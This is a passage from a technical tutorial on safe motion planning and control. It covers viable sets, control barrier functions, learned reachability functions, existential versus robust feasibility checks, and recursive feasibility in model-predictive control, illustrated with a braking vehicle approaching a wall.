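*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives this definition with the opposite sign. Here $\gamma$ is a design parameter, not a discount factor. If the planner starts with $B(x_0) \le 0$ and always takes such an action, then after $k$ steps $B(x_k) \le (1-\gamma)^k B(x_0) \le 0$, so the planner never violates the constraint.

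The parameter $\gamma$ limits how fast the system may approach the boundary of the set. For the vehicle, let $B = v(v-1)/2 - d$. With $\gamma = 1$, the condition only requires the next state to be viable, so the vehicle may coast at speed 5 from 15 metres. The minimum distance for coasting rises to 20 metres with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 60 metres with $\gamma = 0.1$, although the set is the same in all three cases. Yang and colleagues saw this effect in their braking experiments, where a controller with a barrier condition slowed down well before the boundary, while one with a Hamilton-Jacobi condition on the same set could wait until it reached the boundary.

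*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under this theorem, a system without controls stays in a set exactly when it never moves outwards at the boundary. Barrier functions extend the condition to the whole set and to systems with controls. In continuous time, the extended condition also drives the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside.

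A barrier function takes little computation to use. In many robot models the action enters the equations linearly, so the condition becomes a linear inequality, and a small optimisation finds the permitted action closest to the one another controller proposed. Finding a valid barrier function is much harder, and the constraint itself is usually not one. For example, $B = -d$ fails for the vehicle because no action can keep a vehicle at the wall with speed 5 from going through.

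Ames and colleagues describe a way to construct $B$ from an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking hard. For each state, the designer simulates the manoeuvre and sets $B$ to the largest value of $h$ during it. For the vehicle and the wall, this gives the exact viable set because full braking is the best way to avoid the wall. If the vehicle could also swerve, simulating only braking would miss some viable states and give an inner approximation. This method needs no grid, but a continuous-time controller also needs the gradient of $B$, which takes much more computation to estimate as the number of state variables grows. Another option is to search for a polynomial that satisfies the conditions, but this works only if the dynamics are also polynomial.

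### Sets that are too small or too large

Yang and colleagues gave their braking vehicle, which can slow by at most 10 metres per second squared, the barrier function

$$B(d,v) = -d + kv^2.$$

In continuous time, full braking from speed $v$ covers $v^2/20$ metres, so $k = 0.05$ is the exact value. Other values get the set wrong in one direction or the other:

| $k$ | Room required at 10 m/s | Error |
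|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 m | Excludes viable states |
| 0.05 | 5 m | None in continuous time |
| 0.025 | 2.5 m | Admits dead ends |

With $k = 0.5$, the vehicle has to drive as if its brakes were ten times weaker. In the experiments, it began to slow immediately from states where it had kept its speed at first with $k = 0.05$. This reduces performance but not safety. With $k = 0.025$, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, 2.5 metres from the obstacle, would pass the check but still hit the obstacle at 7 metres per second under full braking.

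The barrier condition can detect the dangerous error. Under full braking, $B$ changes at the rate $v(1 - 20k)$. For $k$ below 0.05 this is positive, so a vehicle on the boundary leaves the set whatever it does, and the condition fails. For any larger $k$ the condition holds on the boundary, even if the set is much smaller than necessary. In other systems too, a set that contains a dead end cannot be control invariant, so a complete check of every state will find a failure, but it will not show whether the set is smaller than it has to be.

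The check has to use the dynamics of the system being controlled. Yang and colleagues' simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and during each step the vehicle moves at the speed it had when the step began. Stopping from 10 metres per second then takes 5.5 metres, so even $k = 0.05$ admits a few dead ends. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024) addresses a related problem, in which a continuous-time condition holds when the controller measures the state but fails before the next measurement. It adds a safety margin proportional to the time between measurements.

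Even an inner approximation is usable only if it is itself control invariant. Suppose a designer's set leaves out the viable state (6, 4) but keeps (10, 5). A vehicle at (10, 5) can stay viable only by braking, which leads to (6, 4), so the planner would find no permitted action even though the vehicle can still stop.

If a designer runs out of computing time and stops the backward recursion early, the result is an outer approximation, because $K_n$ still contains states from which the vehicle can last $n$ steps but then fails. After two rounds, for example, a vehicle at speed 5 needs only 7 metres to be in the set. A safer method starts from a small control invariant set, such as all states in which the vehicle stands still, and in each round adds the states from which one action leads into the set. After four rounds, this set contains every viable state with a speed of 4 or less and none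 with a higher speed. The designer can stop after any round and have a safe set, although stopping after the fourth limits the vehicle to a speed of 4.

How much each error matters also depends on what other checks there are. Kalisiak used learned models of viability to speed up a search for paths. If the model mistook a dead end for a viable state, the search lost some time, but a separate collision check still rejected the bad path. If the model rejected too many viable states, it could block a narrow passage that was the only way to the goal.

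### Learned functions

Neural networks can represent $F$ or $B$ without a grid. In DeepReach, a widely used method for Hamilton-Jacobi problems, a network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of $F$. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), the formula for the output guarantees the correct value at the final time. Training then reduces the mismatch in the differential equation at randomly chosen states, moving gradually backwards in time. The computation required depends on how complicated the boundary of the set is, and the method still performs poorly with many variables and complex dynamics. Feng, Sahin and Thorup (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, point out that continuous-time networks of this kind also need accurate gradients. Their method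 returns to discrete steps and trains backwards in short windows, each starting from the result of the previous one. Other designers train the function by reinforcement learning.

Ordinary training penalises errors in both directions equally, so a network that is accurate on average can still label dead ends as viable. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, found this especially troublesome when one network covers many obstacle arrangements, because it can be wrong about the rare ones without warning. They replaced the equation with an inequality that pushes the remaining error to the safe side, and trained the network to make its set as large as the inequality allowed. On a drone model with ten state variables, their method had markedly fewer collisions than the alternatives. *ConDR* (2026) also trains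 for errors that enlarge the unsafe set without labelling unsafe states as safe.

Training the network to err on the safe side makes dangerous errors less likely, but proving that none remain requires a program to verify the condition over the whole set. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) first shrinks the learned set to make verification easier, then searches for states that break the condition and uses them to correct the network. This kind of verification can restore the guarantee, but Yang and colleagues note that it is often restricted by the same limits on scale that led designers to use networks, and they regard the problem as open.

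## What "a safe continuation exists" does and does not ensure

A state belongs to the viable set if at least one safe continuation starts there. A designer often also needs to know whether a particular action is safe, whether it is still safe on a wet road, or whether the planner will have a safe action left after its next choice. The table lists five checks for questions like these. In the formulas, $x_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ the disturbance at step $t$, and $h(x_t) \le 0$ means that the constraint holds.

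| Check | Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| State | Some safe continuation starts from this state | $\exists u_0, u_1, \dots\ \forall t:\ h(x_t) \le 0$ |
| H-step | This action begins a safe continuation of $H$ steps | Given $u_0$: $\exists u_1, \dots, u_{H-1}\ \forall t \le H:\ h(x_t) \le 0$ |
| Next-state | This action leads to a viable state | Given $u_0$: $\exists u_1, u_2, \dots\ \forall t:\ h(x_t) \le 0$ |
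| Robust | Some way of acting is safe under every disturbance | $\exists \pi\ \forall w_0, w_1, \dots\ \forall t:\ h(x_t) \le 0$ |
| Every-choice | Whatever permitted actions the planner takes, it always has another | $\forall$ permitted $u_0, u_1, \dots\ \forall t$: $x_t$ has a permitted action |

The state, H-step and next-state checks are existential, because one admissible continuation is enough to pass them. The robust check adds a "for all" over disturbances, and the every-choice check adds one over the planner's later decisions.

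### From the state to the action

At (5, 3), the vehicle is 5 metres from the wall at speed 3 and needs 3 metres to stop, so it passes the state check. But coasting leads to (2, 3) and accelerating leads to (1, 4), and both are dead ends. Only braking keeps a safe continuation available. A planner that confirmed that its state was viable and then took the action that moved the vehicle farthest would crash. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls the viable set the largest safe set, but the vehicle is safe there only if its controller chooses actions that keep it in the set.

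The $H$-step check tests an action, but only over the $H$ steps of the forecast. Accelerating at (8, 3) passes for $H = 2$ but fails for $H = 3$. An action can also pass when a crash is already unavoidable, as coasting does at (4, 4) for $H = 1$.

The next-state check closes both gaps. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) collects all pairs of a state and an action that lead to a viable state. A policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state, is safe if and only if it chooses only from these pairs. So if the model is exact, nothing disturbs the system, and the planner applies this check at every step, a designer needs no stricter one.

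### Outcomes the planner does not choose

Suppose that a step of braking removes two units of speed on a dry road but only one on a wet road. At (4, 4), a vehicle on a dry road slows to speed 2 and then stops, which takes 2 metres. On a wet road it slows to 3, 2, 1 and 0, which takes 6 metres, but it has only 4. Braking is safe if the road is dry, and it would pass the next-state check in a model that assumes a dry road, but the planner cannot control whether the road is dry.

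The robust check requires a policy that works in all road conditions. The vehicle needs more room on a wet road than on a dry one, and the difference grows with speed. At speed 10, it needs 20 metres if the road stays dry and 45 metres if it stays wet.

The order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop, and the pedestrian is about to step left or right. For each step, there is a swerve that avoids a collision, but no single swerve works for both, so the car can't guarantee safety if it has to commit first. A check that assumes the planner sees the disturbance before acting would pass this case, while a check that assumes the planner acts first would reject it.

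Neither the existential check nor the robust check measures how likely a crash is. From (4, 4), a vehicle that brakes fully hits the wall only if the road is wet on both of the first two steps. If each step is independently wet with probability $q$, the probability of a crash is $q^2$, which is 0.01% when $q$ is 1% and 81% when $q$ is 90%. The existential check passes in both cases and the robust check fails in both. The risk also depends on whether the steps are correlated. If the road is either wet throughout or dry throughout, a 1% chance of a wet road means a 1% chance of a crash, a hundred times the probability when the steps are independent.

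### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Research on automated planning has names for similar distinctions, although its plans usually have to reach a goal rather than keep a constraint forever. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) defines three kinds of plan for actions that can have several outcomes. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal, while a strong plan is certain to reach it. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. Every run can always still end, and any run that ends does so at the goal.

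*Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) gives the example of a harbour that moves cargo from a ship to one of two gates. Parking an item puts it in one of two parking areas or a transit area, depending on where there is space. Delivering it from a parking area may take it to a gate or another transit area.

- A weak plan is to unload the item, park it, and deliver it if it is in the first parking area. The plan has no instruction for an item that ends up in the second area or in transit.
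- A strong plan has an instruction for each of these places. Whatever happens, the item reaches a gate after at most five actions.
- If only the second gate will do, no strong plan exists, because a delivery may come out at the first. A strong cyclic plan sends such an item back to the harbour to try again.

The strong plan has to be a policy, because no fixed list of actions works for every outcome of parking. An item in the first parking area is ready for delivery, but an item in transit has to move to a parking area first.

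The simplest algorithm Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describe finds weak plans by looking for any path to the goal, as if the planner could choose each action's outcome as well as the action. A planner makes the same mistake if it finds a safe future for the vehicle at (4, 4) by assuming a dry road. The weak plan corresponds to an existential check over both actions and outcomes, and the strong plan corresponds to the robust check.

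A strong cyclic plan applies an existential condition everywhere. At every state the plan could lead to, the goal must be reachable by some outcome. The plan therefore never enters a dead end, but it may never reach the goal. The harbour's cyclic plan also sends items back from the second parking area, so if the first area stays full, an item can travel back and forth for ever. Nau (2022), in *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Domain Models*, accordingly limits the guarantee of reaching the goal to "fair" runs, which are roughly those in which an outcome that keeps having a chance to happen eventually does.

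### Initial and endless feasibility

Robustness concerns choices the planner does not make, but a planner can also ruin its position through choices its own check permits. Yang and colleagues distinguish two properties of a state. A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the planner's constraints over its forecast. It is endlessly feasible if it and every later state are initially feasible, whichever initially feasible policy the planner follows.

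Suppose the vehicle's planner permits any action that passes the H-step check with $H = 2$. The vehicle has a two-step plan at (5, 3), so that state is initially feasible. It also passes the robust check, since full braking stops the vehicle in time on a wet road. But the planner also permits coasting, because coasting and then braking takes the vehicle exactly to the wall. Coasting leaves the vehicle at (2, 3), where every two-step plan hits the wall, so (5, 3) is not endlessly feasible.

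Surprisingly, under this definition a parked vehicle is endlessly feasible 7 metres from the wall but not 100 metres from it, because the extra room allows it to pick up more speed than a two-step forecast can handle. From 8 metres away, it can accelerate three times, covering $1 + 2 + 3 = 6$ metres, and each acceleration passes the two-step check. This takes it to (2, 3) again. From 7 metres, the third acceleration would leave it 1 metre from the wall at speed 3, and the check rejects that in time. From more than 8 metres, the vehicle can creep forward to 8 metres and then do the same.

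A longer forecast has opposite effects on the two properties:

| Steps checked | Metres needed at speed 5 to be initially feasible | Greatest distance at which a parked vehicle is endlessly feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 23 |

As the check gets stronger, fewer states pass it, but more of those that pass are safe whatever the planner does next. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if a planner's constraint is weaker than the real one, weakening it further can only add initially feasible states and remove endlessly feasible ones. The viable set always contains the endlessly feasible states and lies within the set of initially feasible ones.

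Yang and colleagues chose the stricter definition because a planner often has several plans that satisfy its constraints, and its objective determines which one it executes. A guarantee that covers all of these plans still holds if the objective changes. It also holds if the solver runs out of time and returns a plan that is admissible but not the best.

Yang and colleagues remark that the corresponding property in model-predictive control, persistent or recursive feasibility, is "typically an existential property", meaning that some action or policy keeps the later problems solvable. Elsewhere in the tutorial they tie it to one particular policy, which always executes the optimal plan. They also credit earlier work in control with a notion called strong feasibility, which covers every plan that solves the problem. Since control theory has both versions, a designer who reads that a controller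 is "recursively feasible" should find out which one its proof establishes. The usual proof, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sketches, shifts the old plan forward by one step and appends a safe action. This works for any admissible plan, but it assumes an exact model and fixed constraints. *Once upon a time step* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions that account for model errors and disturbances.

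### Keeping a permitted action available

The next-state check satisfies the every-choice condition when it uses the exact viable set, because every action it permits leads to a viable state, and every viable state has a permitted action. Yang and colleagues list this check as one of two constraints that make the initially feasible states the same as the endlessly feasible ones. The other enforces the real constraint over an infinite forecast.

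A designer who adds rules can leave a state with no safe continuation. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* defines a "control constraint" as a set of permitted state-action pairs in which every pair leads to a state that still has a permitted action. The pairs that lead to viable states form the largest control constraint, but a smaller selection of them may not be one. A designer can safely delete pairs as long as every state keeps at least one. Forbidding the vehicle to accelerate is therefore harmless, because braking is always available. But a comfort rule against braking at speed 4 would leave the vehicle with no permitted action at (6, 4), where braking is the only way to stay viable.

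Combining two rules that are each safe alone can also leave a planner with no permitted action. Suppose one team permits a car to pass an obstacle only on the left and another team permits it to pass only on the right. The planner cannot obey both rules once it is too late for the car to stop.

### Viability and invariance kernels

The viability kernel, or viable set, contains the states from which at least one course of action satisfies the constraint forever, while the invariance kernel contains those from which every course of action does. For the vehicle and the wall, the invariance kernel is empty, because a vehicle that keeps accelerating will eventually reach the wall from any distance. The invariance kernel is more useful for systems that nobody controls, or where the guarantee has to hold whatever the controller does.

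If a next-state check removes every action that leads out of the viable set, the planner can safely choose any action that remains. The viable set is then the invariance kernel of the restricted system. This is why a safety filter can protect a system from a controller that its designer does not trust.

"All" is not automatically stronger than "some", however. *Dynamical Packaging Systems* (2026) defines three kernels for a system that moves between states in discrete steps:

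- The "exists" kernel contains the states where at least one endless safe path begins. If there are finitely many states, such a path must eventually repeat one, so it is enough to find a safe route to a loop. For the vehicle, standing still is such a loop.
- The "for all" kernel contains the states from which every finite path is safe. This includes paths that stop because no further move is possible.
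- A stricter "for all" kernel also requires every reachable state to have a next state.

A safe state with no way forward belongs to the "for all" kernel but not to the "exists" kernel. A planner with no permitted actions passes a "for all" test in the same way. At (4, 4), the statement "every action that the next-state check permits is safe" is true because the check permits none. A test that counts only unsafe permitted actions would therefore give this state a perfect score. The every-choice check avoids this by requiring a permitted action at every step.

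Terminology varies between authors. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which concerns controlling an object's orientation, uses "viability kernel" in the robust sense, for the states from which a controller can keep the system safe "regardless of the disturbance realization". *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) uses a separate term, "discriminating kernel", when the controller faces a disturbance. A reader told that a planner "stays in the viability kernel" therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the guarantee covers disturbances such as a wet road.

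### A continuation that exists but is not followed

Coasting from (8, 3) passes the next-state check because the vehicle could brake from (5, 3). If the planner coasts again instead, the vehicle reaches the dead end at (2, 3). The check establishes that the vehicle can stop from (5, 3), but whether it does depends on what controls it next.

Philosophers disagree about how much this difference should matter in deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) presents the standard case. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper. If the professor agrees and does the review, the student will receive a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but never does the review, the student will receive no offer. The professor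 could do the review but, after agreeing, would not. Possibilists hold that the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best available course of action, while actualists hold that the professor ought to decline, because a second-rate offer is better than the result that agreeing would lead to.

An existential check is possibilist in this sense because it admits an action based on later actions that may never be taken. The professor fails through weakness of character, but the encyclopedia notes that ignorance or lack of dexterity can have the same effect, and these have closer parallels in planners. A later planner may optimise an objective that favours coasting, or it may fail to find the safe plan, especially if it samples candidates at random.

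The actualist alternative is to check the policy that will really be in control. For a given policy $\pi$, the condition becomes

$$u_t = \pi(x_t) \ \text{ and } \ h(x_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } t.$$

The formula contains no "there exists" because the policy fixes every action. Yang and colleagues therefore define feasibility separately for states and for policies. They prove that the states from which a given policy is endlessly feasible always lie within the viable set, but how much of the set these states cover depends on the policy. In the braking task, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning under a ten-step constraint. The viable set stayed the same during training, while the policy's safe region grew from a small area after 10 rounds to nearly that of the optimal controller after 10,000. After 10 rounds, the policy still crashed from some viable states at high speed.

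Checking the actual policy has disadvantages too, because the result is no longer valid once the policy changes and the check rejects states that a better controller could handle. A designer can instead make the later behaviour match the assumption, either by repeating the next-state check before every action or by storing the safe continuation and following it unless a better one is found. If the check is applied only once and another controller then takes over, that controller may not follow a safe continuation.

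### What the existential check is good for

Passing the check proves that at least one safe continuation exists, which is useful partly because it is easy to confirm. If a planner finds that the vehicle can stop, it can output the sequence of braking actions, and simulating that one sequence is enough to confirm the result. The sequence must end in a state where the vehicle can safely stay, such as at rest. Otherwise, it proves safety only for the duration of the sequence.

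Failing the H-step check proves that an action has no continuation that stays safe for all time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that no control can keep the system safe for all time from outside the viability kernel, so a better planner, a longer search or a different objective will not help. A short forecast is enough to prove this. For example, accelerating at (8, 3) fails the three-step check, so it also fails every longer one. An action that passes the H-step check may still fail a longer one.

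Only a complete search or a mathematical argument can prove that no safe continuation exists. If 300 random plans all hit the wall, a safe one may still exist. When the check uses an approximate viable set, the designer can trust a pass only if the set is an inner approximation, meaning that it contains only viable states. This is why *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* requires under-approximating every kernel in a safety analysis. Trusting a failure requires an outer approximation, which contains every viable state. A set computed on an ordinary grid may be neither.

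Planning algorithms use both results to build strong cyclic plans out of weak ones. The method in Nau's lectures finds a weak plan, looks for places where the plan could end without reaching the goal, and finds another weak plan from each of those. If no plan exists from some place, the algorithm forbids every action that could lead there. In one version of the harbour, moving an item out of a transit area can take it to a place with no exit, so the algorithm forbids that move. This leaves the transit area without a plan, so the algorithm also forbids delivery from the second parking area, which could lead to the transit area, and sends items in the parking area back to the harbour instead. Nau prefers this method because a weak plan has to handle only one outcome of each action, which makes it much easier to find.

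Running an optimistic check alongside a robust one gives a planner three possible results. At speed 10, a vehicle less than 20 metres from the wall will hit it even on a dry road. From 45 metres or more, it can stop on any road. In between, the outcome depends on the weather, and the designer needs probabilities to decide how much risk to accept. A state passes the existential check whether it has one safe continuation or a million, so a designer who cares about that difference has to estimate the share of futures that remain admissible, called the feasible-future mass.

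## Keeping the guarantee from step to step: model-predictive control

A planner that checks feasibility before every action also needs a guarantee that the check will succeed at the next step. The standard way to provide this in model-predictive control is to add one condition on where each plan must end. A short proof then shows that if the planner finds an admissible plan now, it will find one at every later step.

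### The optimisation problem

At each step, the controller measures the state $x$ and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k) + V_f(x_N)$$

subject to

- $x_0 = x$ and $x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k)$,
- $h(x_k) \le 0$ and $u_k \in U$ for $k = 0,\dots,N-1$,
- $x_N \in X_f$.

Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step, $V_f$ estimates the cost after the horizon, $U$ is the set of actions the hardware can carry out, and $X_f$ is the terminal set, which lies inside the set of states that satisfy the constraint. As before, the controller executes only $u_0$, then solves the problem again.

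In the standard textbook *Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) write $\mathcal{U}_N(x)$ for the set of action sequences that meet all these conditions from state $x$, and $\mathcal{X}_N$ for the set of states where at least one such sequence exists. The controller minimises the cost only over $\mathcal{U}_N(x)$, which makes it a feasibility-first planner. In practice, a solver usually handles the constraints and the cost together instead of listing the admissible sequences first, but any sequence it returns must be in $\mathcal{U}_N(x)$.

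This form can also express limits that link one step to the next. For example, if braking can change by only a limited amount per step, the designer can add the previous action to the state. The limit then becomes an ordinary constraint on the state and the action.

The controller also never has to compute $\mathcal{X}_N$. It solves the problem only for the current state, whereas dynamic programming solves it for every state, which is rarely practical with more than a few state variables. Rawlings and colleagues regard this difference as the reason model-predictive control is so useful.

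The constraint $h(x_k) \le 0$ covers only the forecast, so the terminal condition $x_N \in X_f$ has to account for everything after step $N$. Without that condition, the problem would amount to the same check that let the vehicle accelerate from 8 metres at speed 3 into a dead end.

### Recursive feasibility by shift and append

A planning problem is recursively feasible if solving it now implies that it will be solvable at every later step. The proof requires a control invariant terminal set and goes as follows:

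1. Suppose the controller has found an admissible sequence $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$, which leads through $x_1, x_2, \dots$ to a state $x_N$ in $X_f$.
2. It executes $u_0$. If the model is exact, the system is now in $x_1$.
3. Drop $u_0$ and keep the tail $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$. From $x_1$, the tail leads through the same states as before, so it satisfies the constraints and ends in $x_N$.
4. The tail is one action short. Since $x_N$ is in $X_f$, there is a permitted action $u$ that keeps the system in $X_f$. Append it.
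5. The sequence $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}, u$ is admissible from $x_1$, so the new problem has a solution. The same argument applies at the next step, and so on without end.

The cost does not appear anywhere in the proof, so the guarantee does not depend on the objective.

The argument also determines how $\mathcal{X}_N$ changes with the horizon $N$. Let $\mathcal{X}_0 = X_f$, and let $\mathcal{X}_j$ contain every state that satisfies the constraint and from which some action leads into $\mathcal{X}_{j-1}$. Rawlings and colleagues prove that if $X_f$ is control invariant, then so is every $\mathcal{X}_j$, and each contains the one before. A longer horizon therefore enlarges the region where the controller works without adding dead ends. For the vehicle, taking $X_f$ to be the states in which it stands still gives the growing inner approximation of the viable set described earlier, but the controller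 does not have to store it.

If the constraints change over time, a fixed terminal set may no longer work. For example, if the obstacle is an oncoming lorry instead of a wall, it can still hit a car that has stopped. Rawlings and colleagues replace $X_f$ with a sequence of sets, one for each time step, so that from every state in one set, some action leads into the next. The proof then works as before, but the designer has to know in advance how the constraints will change.

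### Terminal sets for the vehicle

For the vehicle at (8, 3), 8 metres from the wall at speed 3, the simplest terminal set is "stopped", meaning every state with speed 0 that is not past the wall. This set is control invariant because a stationary vehicle can remain stationary.

With a horizon of 2, no plan is admissible, because two steps of braking leave the vehicle moving at speed 1. With a horizon of 3, the only admissible plan is to brake three times. A horizon of 4 also permits the plan "coast, brake, brake, brake", which covers 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 metres. Accelerating from this state is not admissible at any horizon, because the vehicle would then cover at least 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10 metres before stopping, which is too far.

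| Terminal set | Horizon | Permitted first actions at (8, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or 2 | Accelerate, coast, brake |
| None | 3 or more | Coast, brake |
| Stopped | 1 or 2 | None |
| Stopped | 3 | Brake |
| Stopped | 4 or more | Coast, brake |
| Whole viable set | 1 or more | Coast, brake |

When the horizon is short, a planner without a terminal set permits an action that leads to a crash, while a planner with "stopped" as its terminal set rejects some safe actions. For example, with a horizon of 4, the second planner must always be able to stop within the three steps after its next action, so it can never exceed speed 3, even with the wall a kilometre away.

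The case in the last row does not need a long horizon. If $X_f$ is the whole viable set, a one-step plan is admissible exactly when its action leads to a viable state, which is the next-state check. Looking further ahead can still improve the score but does not change which actions are permitted. Designers therefore choose between computing a large terminal set beforehand and using a small one while planning further ahead at every step.

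Suppose the planner uses "stopped" and a horizon of 4, and tries to cover as much distance as possible. From (8, 3) its best plan is to coast and then brake three times, stopping 2 metres short of the wall. It coasts and reaches (5, 3). Shifting the plan and appending "stand still" gives an admissible plan that covers 3 metres. The planner finds a better one, "brake, coast, brake, brake", which covers 5 metres and stops exactly at the wall. It brakes and reaches (3, 2), where every best plan again ends at rest against the wall. The planner can replace the shifted plan at each step, but the shifted plan guarantees that at least one admissible plan exists.

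Fridovich-Keil (2020), in *Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy*, studies a simulated car that cannot stop. It moves at constant speed, has a minimum turning radius and explores an unknown environment. An ordinary planner could take this car into a dead end too narrow to turn around in. The thesis's method builds a graph of states in the space already known to be free, and accepts a trajectory only if it reaches the goal directly or leaves the car able to return safely to its starting state. Returning to the start therefore replaces stopping as the safe fallback. By exploring this way, the car will eventually find a viable route to the goal if one exists.

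### The emergency-braking experiment

Yang and colleagues also used their braking vehicle, which can slow by at most 10 metres per second squared, to compare constraints that account for the longer future with constraints that do not. The model-predictive controller plans ten 0.1-second steps ahead and minimises the sum of squared decelerations. The team ran it from a range of starting distances and speeds and recorded whether it always had a solution or eventually had none.

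They tried four kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What must hold | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | $d \ge 0$ for the next $n$ steps | Nearly the whole viable set at $n = 10$ |
| Barrier function | $B = -d + kv^2$ is at most 0 now and at most $0.9B$ at the next step | The viable set at $k = 0.05$ |
| Safety index | $\phi = 0.12 - d^m + kv$ is at most 0 now and at the next step | The viable set at $m = 0.5$, $k = 0.23$ |
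| Hamilton-Jacobi | $F = -d + v^2/20$ is at most 0 now and at the next step | The viable set |

Three of the four constraints, all but the pointwise one, require the next state to lie in a chosen set that accounts for later steps, much as a controller with a horizon of 1 and a terminal set does.

The pointwise constraint causes crashes that the vehicle could have avoided. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, 10 metres from the obstacle, needs 5.5 metres to stop. With $n = 2$, the controller checks only the next 0.2 seconds, in which the vehicle covers 2 metres. From 10 metres down to 2 metres away, the optimal action that satisfies the constraint is not to brake. One step later, the vehicle is 1 metre away, still at full speed, and the optimisation problem has no solution.

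As with the vehicle and the wall, fewer states had a first solution when the forecast was longer, but more states still had one at later steps. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle must be at least 1.9 metres from the wall for a first solution to exist with $n = 2$, 4.0 metres with $n = 5$ and 5.5 metres with $n = 10$. If it starts braking fully at 1.9 metres, it still hits the wall at 8 metres per second.

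With $m = 2$ and $k = 5$, the safety index gave a set that is cautious at high speed but not control invariant. Yang and colleagues found states where the controller had a solution at first and lost it later. At 10 metres per second, this index requires 7.1 metres of room, more than the 5.5 metres needed to stop. But braking to 5 metres per second uses 4 metres, which leaves about 3 when the index requires 5. The vehicle has then left the set and the controller has no solution, although the vehicle could still stop in another 1.5 metres. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to a violated design rule that limits how $m$ and $k$ may be combined given the available braking.

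The experiment uses a vehicle with two state variables, and the team could work out its viable set by hand. It shows what each constraint does, but not how easily a designer could find a good set for a larger system.

### Safety without progress

Recursive feasibility keeps the system within its constraints but does not ensure that it does anything useful. Suppose the vehicle is at rest 2 metres from the wall, and the planner uses the distance objective, a horizon of 4 and "stopped" as the terminal set. The vehicle can cover the 2 metres within the horizon whether it moves at once or waits one step first. If the planner breaks this tie in favour of waiting, it will face the same choice at every step and the vehicle will never move, even though every plan ends at the wall.

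Rawlings and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the terminal cost. From every state $x$ in $X_f$, some action $u$ must keep the system in $X_f$ and also satisfy

$$V_f(f(x,u)) \le V_f(x) - \ell(x,u).$$

The cost of the appended action is then no greater than the resulting decrease in terminal cost. The shifted plan also omits the cost of the step just executed, $\ell(x_0,u_0)$, so its total cost is lower than the previous optimal cost by at least that amount. The new best plan has a cost no higher than the shifted plan's, so the optimal cost falls by at least $\ell(x_0,u_0)$ at every step. If further conditions on the costs make $\ell$ positive away from the target and stop the optimal cost from becoming too large near it, the system converges to the target.

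For the vehicle, let $\ell$ be its distance from the wall. "Stopped at the wall" qualifies as a terminal set, with $V_f = 0$. "Stopped" alone no longer does, because a vehicle standing still 2 metres away adds 2 to the cost at every step without reducing $V_f$. From (8, 3), a horizon of 5 is enough, and the best plan has speeds of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0. The five steps start at distances of 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0 metres, so the plan costs 17. After the first step, the shifted plan costs 9. The cost cannot fall below zero, so the vehicle cannot stay away from the wall forever.

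The smaller terminal set requires a longer horizon. With "stopped" as the terminal set, three steps were enough to find a plan from (8, 3). A vehicle parked 100 metres away needs only one step to satisfy "stopped", but 20 steps to reach the wall and stop there. A designer who wants only safety can therefore use a much larger terminal set than one who also wants a proof that the vehicle will arrive.

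### When the solver does not find the best plan

The argument so far has assumed that the solver finds the optimal admissible plan. Nonlinear problems usually have many local minima, and a solver with limited time cannot be expected to find the global one. Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999), in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, showed that under mild conditions the controller still brings the system to its target.

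Rawlings and colleagues describe a version that uses the shifted plan as a starting point. In the vehicle example, this plan reduced the cost from 17 to 9 without any optimisation. The solver can use the available time to try to improve on it. The controller accepts any admissible plan with a cost no higher than the starting point's; otherwise, it uses the starting point.

The controller's behaviour now depends on its stored plan as well as on the system's state, so the proof has to treat the two together as one extended state. In addition, when the system is already in $X_f$, the controller replaces any stored plan whose cost exceeds $V_f(x)$ with the plan that a simple local control rule would follow. This prevents the controller from following a high-cost detour when the system is almost at its target.

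The method still needs a first admissible plan, a suitable terminal set and terminal cost, and an accurate model, but it does not need the best plan. If only the constraints matter, the cost condition is also unnecessary.

### Designs without a terminal set

A terminal set can be hard to find, and requiring plans to end in it makes the optimisation harder. Problems that limit only the actions are usually easier to solve, so designers often want to leave the terminal set out.

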